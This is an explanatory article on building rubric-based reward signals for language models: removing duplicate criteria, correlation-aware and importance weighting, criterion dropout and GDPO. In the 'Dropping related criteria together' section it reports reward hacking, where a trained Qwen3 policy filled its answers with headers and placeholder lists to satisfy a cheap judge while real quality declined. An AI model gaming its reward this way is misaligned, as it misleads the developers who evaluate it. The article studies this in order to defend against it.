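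Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and the rubric has four equally weighted criteria: the dose is correct, the writing is clear, the prose reads well, and the answer is easy to understand. A clumsy answer with the right dose meets only the first criterion and scores 0.25, while a fluent answer with a dangerous dose meets the other three and scores 0.75. Doubling the weight on the dose only narrows the scores to 0.4 and 0.6. The correct answer wins only if the dose has more than three times the weight of each clarity criterion. If the developer then adds a learned model that also rewards clear writing, clarity counts a fourth time.

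A gate on the dose would stop the dangerous answer from scoring highest, but among answers that pass the gate, clarity would still have too much weight relative to the other criteria.

Overlap of this kind is common in rubrics written by language models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, an elbow injury. One criterion requires the response to give the peak age as 2 to 3 years, and another requires it to give the same interval in a separate sentence.

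### Telling duplicates from prerequisites

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives two tests for redundancy. In the additional-signal test, the designer asks whether scoring two criteria separately reveals anything that one score would not. In the remove-one test, the designer deletes a criterion and asks whether the rubric now evaluates something different or only distributes its points differently. Criteria that fail these tests include near-copies and criteria that another criterion fully covers.

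Related criteria are not always redundant. Code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but "compiles" and "passes the tests" still measure different things, because some programs compile and then fail. The guide treats "compiles" as a prerequisite and keeps both criteria. A designer can see the difference by grading a batch of responses and counting the combinations:

| Pair of criteria | Both satisfied | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
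| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear writing" and "easy to understand" | Common | Rare | Rare | Common |
| "Compiles" and "passes the tests" | Common | Common | Never | Common |
| "Correct dose" and "clear writing" | Common | Common | Common | Common |

The counts aren't enough to decide every case. The two criteria about nursemaid's elbow would produce the same pattern as the compiler and the tests, since a response can't give the interval in a separate sentence without giving it, just as code can't pass the tests without compiling. The designer has to decide whether meeting the stricter criterion deserves extra reward. Passing the tests does, but putting the interval in a separate sentence probably doesn't.

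Aich and colleagues also compute a redundancy score, the average cosine similarity of all pairs of criteria with a similarity of at least 0.8. To test it, they had a language model add paraphrases of half the criteria to each of 60 expert-written rubrics, and the score rose. They introduced seven other faults in the same way, and the score did not respond to any of them. But paraphrases with identical meaning are the easiest overlap to find, so the score may miss criteria that overlap only in part.

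Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted a few criteria from the generated rubrics in a reward model's training data and retrained the model. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, never changed by more than 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria are redundant, but accuracy would also have stayed about the same if the deleted criteria had nothing to do with people's choices.

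Designers who find duplicate criteria should delete the extra copies rather than merge them into one long criterion. Aich and colleagues warn that a compound criterion gives no partial credit. Merging criteria also raised one of their measures of relevance, so a compound criterion can look better than it is.

### Filtering and weighting by correlation

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) filters out overlapping criteria and weights the rest to account for any remaining overlap. A language model first drafts a rubric from the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Splitting tends to create overlap, so the model rejects new criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The procedure also discards criteria that favour a weak model's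 answers over a strong model's, and stops after 15 rejections. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The weights on the remaining criteria are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which records how much each score varies and how closely each pair varies together. Multiplying the scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns them into uncorrelated scores with equal variance, a step called whitening. The method then gives the whitened scores equal weight.

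For two criteria with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, each row of $\Sigma$ adds up to $1 + \rho$. This makes $\mathbf{1}$ an eigenvector of the matrix, so the formula simplifies to

$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

compared with 1 for a criterion that is uncorrelated with the others. At a correlation of 0.5, the two criteria get 0.82 each. As the correlation approaches 1, they get 0.71 each, or 1.41 together. For $r$ equally correlated criteria the total is $r/\sqrt{1+(r-1)\rho}$, which approaches $\sqrt{r}$. (The formula fails for perfect duplicates, because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse.)

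| Correlation | Two criteria, equal weights | Two criteria, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | Two criteria, $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Three criteria, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Near 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |

The correction therefore removes only part of the double counting. In the painkiller example, three clarity criteria with correlations of 0.9 still outweigh the dose by 1.79 to 1.

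The fourth column shows a full correction, derived from the same theory, that counts two near-copies as one criterion. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the rubric's error rate that shrinks as $(w^\top\mu)^2 / (w^\top\Sigma w)$ grows, where $\mu_k$ measures how well criterion $k$ tracks the true preference. The weights that maximise this ratio are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ if every criterion tracks preferences equally well. But estimating $\mu$ requires labelled preferences, which the method is meant to avoid. Shen and colleagues instead assume that the signal is spread evenly over the whitened scores. For two near-copies, this means assuming that each tracks preferences 1.41 times as well as an independent criterion does, which is hard to justify if one is a paraphrase of the other.

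Correlation is also an imperfect measure of redundancy. If half of all programs compile and 40% pass their tests, the two criteria have a correlation of 0.82, so the formula treats compiling, which is a prerequisite for passing, much like a duplicate of it. Two different qualities can also correlate because good responses tend to have both. With a rubric of 20 criteria, inverting the estimated matrix requires at least 21 sampled responses to the same prompt, unless the matrix is stabilised in some other way.

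The weights still helped in practice. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on two sets of response pairs, and the scores of two small models trained on the rubrics.

| Weights on the filtered rubrics | JudgeBench, 350 pairs | PPE, 10,200 human preferences | Qwen3-4B after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
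| Correlation-aware | 73.3% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The gain over equal weights on JudgeBench is about 12 pairs, which could be chance, but the similar gain on PPE is too large to be chance. The weights also mattered more as rubrics grew. When the researchers let the procedure run until 20 rejections, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with equal weights and stayed at 73.1% with correlation-aware ones. Their ablations did not isolate the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributes.

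### Weighting by importance

Removing overlap doesn't make the dose count for more than clarity. Deleting two of the clarity criteria and weighting the rest equally leaves the correct and dangerous answers tied. Equal weights can also fail when no criteria overlap. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing.

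Their method gets importance weights from a language model instead of fitting them to preference data. The model compares every pair of criteria by importance for the prompt, once in each display order. If the answers agree, the more important criterion gets a ratio of $\alpha$ to the other. If they disagree, or the model rates the criteria as equally important or overlapping, the ratio is 1. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios. If the ratios are all consistent, these weights reproduce them exactly. If the ratios are too inconsistent, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier reasons.

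In the painkiller example, the model should rate the dose above each clarity criterion and rate the clarity criteria equally, which gives weights in the ratio $\alpha : 1 : 1 : 1$. Because each of the three nearly identical clarity criteria has its own weight, the dose outweighs them combined only if $\alpha$ is more than 3.

| Method | Weight on the dose | Total weight on clarity | Higher score |
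| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 1 | 3 | Dangerous answer |
| Correlation-aware weights, $\rho = 0.9$ | 1 | 1.79 | Dangerous answer |
| Importance weights, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 | 3 | Dangerous answer |
| Importance weights, $\alpha = 4$ | 4 | 3 | Correct answer |
| Two copies deleted, equal weights | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Two copies deleted, importance weights, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 | 1 | Correct answer |

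Deleting duplicates first is the more dependable order, since the result then doesn't rest on $\alpha$ being larger than the number of copies.

Yang, Pan and colleagues compared weighting methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. Equal weights averaged 73.0% accuracy. The correlation-aware weights of Shen and colleagues added 1.7 points, and the importance weights added 2.6. The team chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method a little. But in a test on four benchmarks, every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upwards gave higher average accuracy than the correlation-aware weights.

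The team also trained three small language models on each reward. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B won 56.2% of comparisons after training with equal weights, 55.5% with correlation-aware weights and 59.8% with importance weights. Importance weights did best in nearly all of these tests. They require many queries for long rubrics, because comparing every pair of 20 criteria in both orders takes 380 queries per prompt.

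### Dropping related criteria together

Yang, Guo and colleagues study overlap through reward hacking. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the policy on questions from a different benchmark. In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Late in training, responses were mostly headers and placeholder lists that satisfied generic criteria.

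One remedy is to leave out a random share of the criteria at each training step. Every response to a given prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

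Ordinary dropout is a weaker defence when criteria are duplicated. If each of three copies is dropped independently 50% of the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the trick. Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which removes all three copies 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout with the stronger judge in all six reported comparisons. Most of these comparisons use one run per method. In the only setting with two runs per method, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs, which the main comparison leaves out.

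Grouping by wording also produces errors. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, it put the two criteria about a peak at 2 to 3 years into different groups, so one can be kept when the other is dropped.

Dropout doesn't correct the extra weight of duplicate criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that leaving out a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies a response's expected advantage over its group by $1 - f$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This scales clarity and the dose equally, so clarity still outweighs the dose three to one on average. A developer who uses dropout against reward hacking still needs to delete or reweight the duplicates.

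### When repetition signals importance

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, deliberately keep similar criteria. They prompt a language model to write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), then pool the results and delete only exact duplicates. They argue that when several roles independently raise similar points, the agreement can signal that the point matters, and merging the criteria would weaken that signal.

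The argument is sound when the sources are independent. If five doctors write criteria without seeing one another's lists and four of them include the correct dose, their agreement is evidence that the dose matters. The argument is much weaker when one model plays all five doctors, because the model's habits carry over from role to role. It doesn't apply when a model paraphrases its own criteria or splits one into parts.

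With a small Qwen model, the rubrics Fu and colleagues generated from five roles reached 55.1% on JudgeBench, against 45.1% for rubrics pooled from five runs of a single generic prompt. Both methods deleted exact duplicates, so the difference shows that roles bring in a wider range of criteria, but it is little evidence on whether keeping near-copies helps. The same set-up could test whether the roles are independent. If five runs of the generic prompt repeat a criterion as often as the five roles do, the roles' agreement on it adds no information.

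Even with independent sources, the number of copies is a poor weight. Four mentions would make the dose four times as important as something one doctor mentioned, and obvious criteria such as clear writing attract mentions easily. A better option is to keep one copy and measure agreement separately. Aich and colleagues use a formula from educational testing for this, the content validity ratio:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

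where $n$ of $N$ experts call the criterion essential. Four votes out of five give 0.6, however many times the criterion appears in the rubric. (Their own experts were also simulated by a language model.) The ratio can inform the weight without multiplying it by the number of copies.

### Fitting one weight per criterion

If the same criteria apply to every prompt, preference data can determine their weights. Compositional preference models, which Go, Korbak and colleagues introduced in 2023, work this way. A language model scores each response on a fixed list of features, such as helpfulness and readability, and a logistic regression fits one weight per feature to people's choices.

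When criterion weights are fitted to people's preferences by regression, overlapping criteria share credit. Suppose people's choices imply that giving the correct dose is worth 3 points and clarity is worth 1. If three clarity criteria always agree, the regression gives them a total weight of 1, and adding a fourth copy changes how that weight is split but not the total. Fitting the weights while holding the learned reward model fixed, as Mu and colleagues did, also accounts for overlap with that model. Regression doesn't work for rubrics written separately for each prompt, because each criterion appears on only one prompt and there is too little data to fit its weight. Correlation-aware weights and importance weights avoid this problem because they don't use preference labels.

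ENCORE, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, looks similar but lacks this protection. It trains a reward model with a separate output for each of ten safety rules and weights the outputs by

$$w_k \propto e^{-H_k/\tau}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$'s ratings, which is highest when the ratings spread evenly over the scale, and $\tau$ is usually 2. The team found that rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting people's choices, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. But the formula looks at each rule alone. Three copies of a rule have the same entropy, so each gets the same weight as the original and together they count three times.

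Entropy can also be misleading for a single rule. If the preferred response always satisfies a pass-or-fail rule and the rejected one never does, half of all ratings are passes. The rule then has the highest possible entropy, even though it predicts every choice correctly.

### Keeping the scores separate during training

Separate scores are only useful if the training algorithm doesn't discard the information in them. Standard GRPO adds up the criterion scores, then rescales the totals for each prompt. Suppose each prompt has two responses, scored on two criteria. On one prompt, the better response satisfies both criteria and the other satisfies neither. On another, the better response satisfies only one and the other again satisfies neither. The totals are 2 and 0 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second, but rescaling turns both pairs into +1 and −1.

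GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO described by Yang, Guo and colleagues, instead normalises each reward component separately within the group before combining them. The first case now gives +2 and −2 and the second gives +1 and −1, so the policy gets a stronger signal for satisfying both criteria.

If the two criteria are duplicates, however, the stronger signal comes from counting the same thing twice. The painkiller rubric still favours the dangerous answer, which gets +2, while the correct answer gets +1 for the dose and −1 for each of the three clarity criteria, for a total of −2. Designers who use GDPO should therefore remove duplicates before training, since every copy counts in full when criteria are normalised separately.
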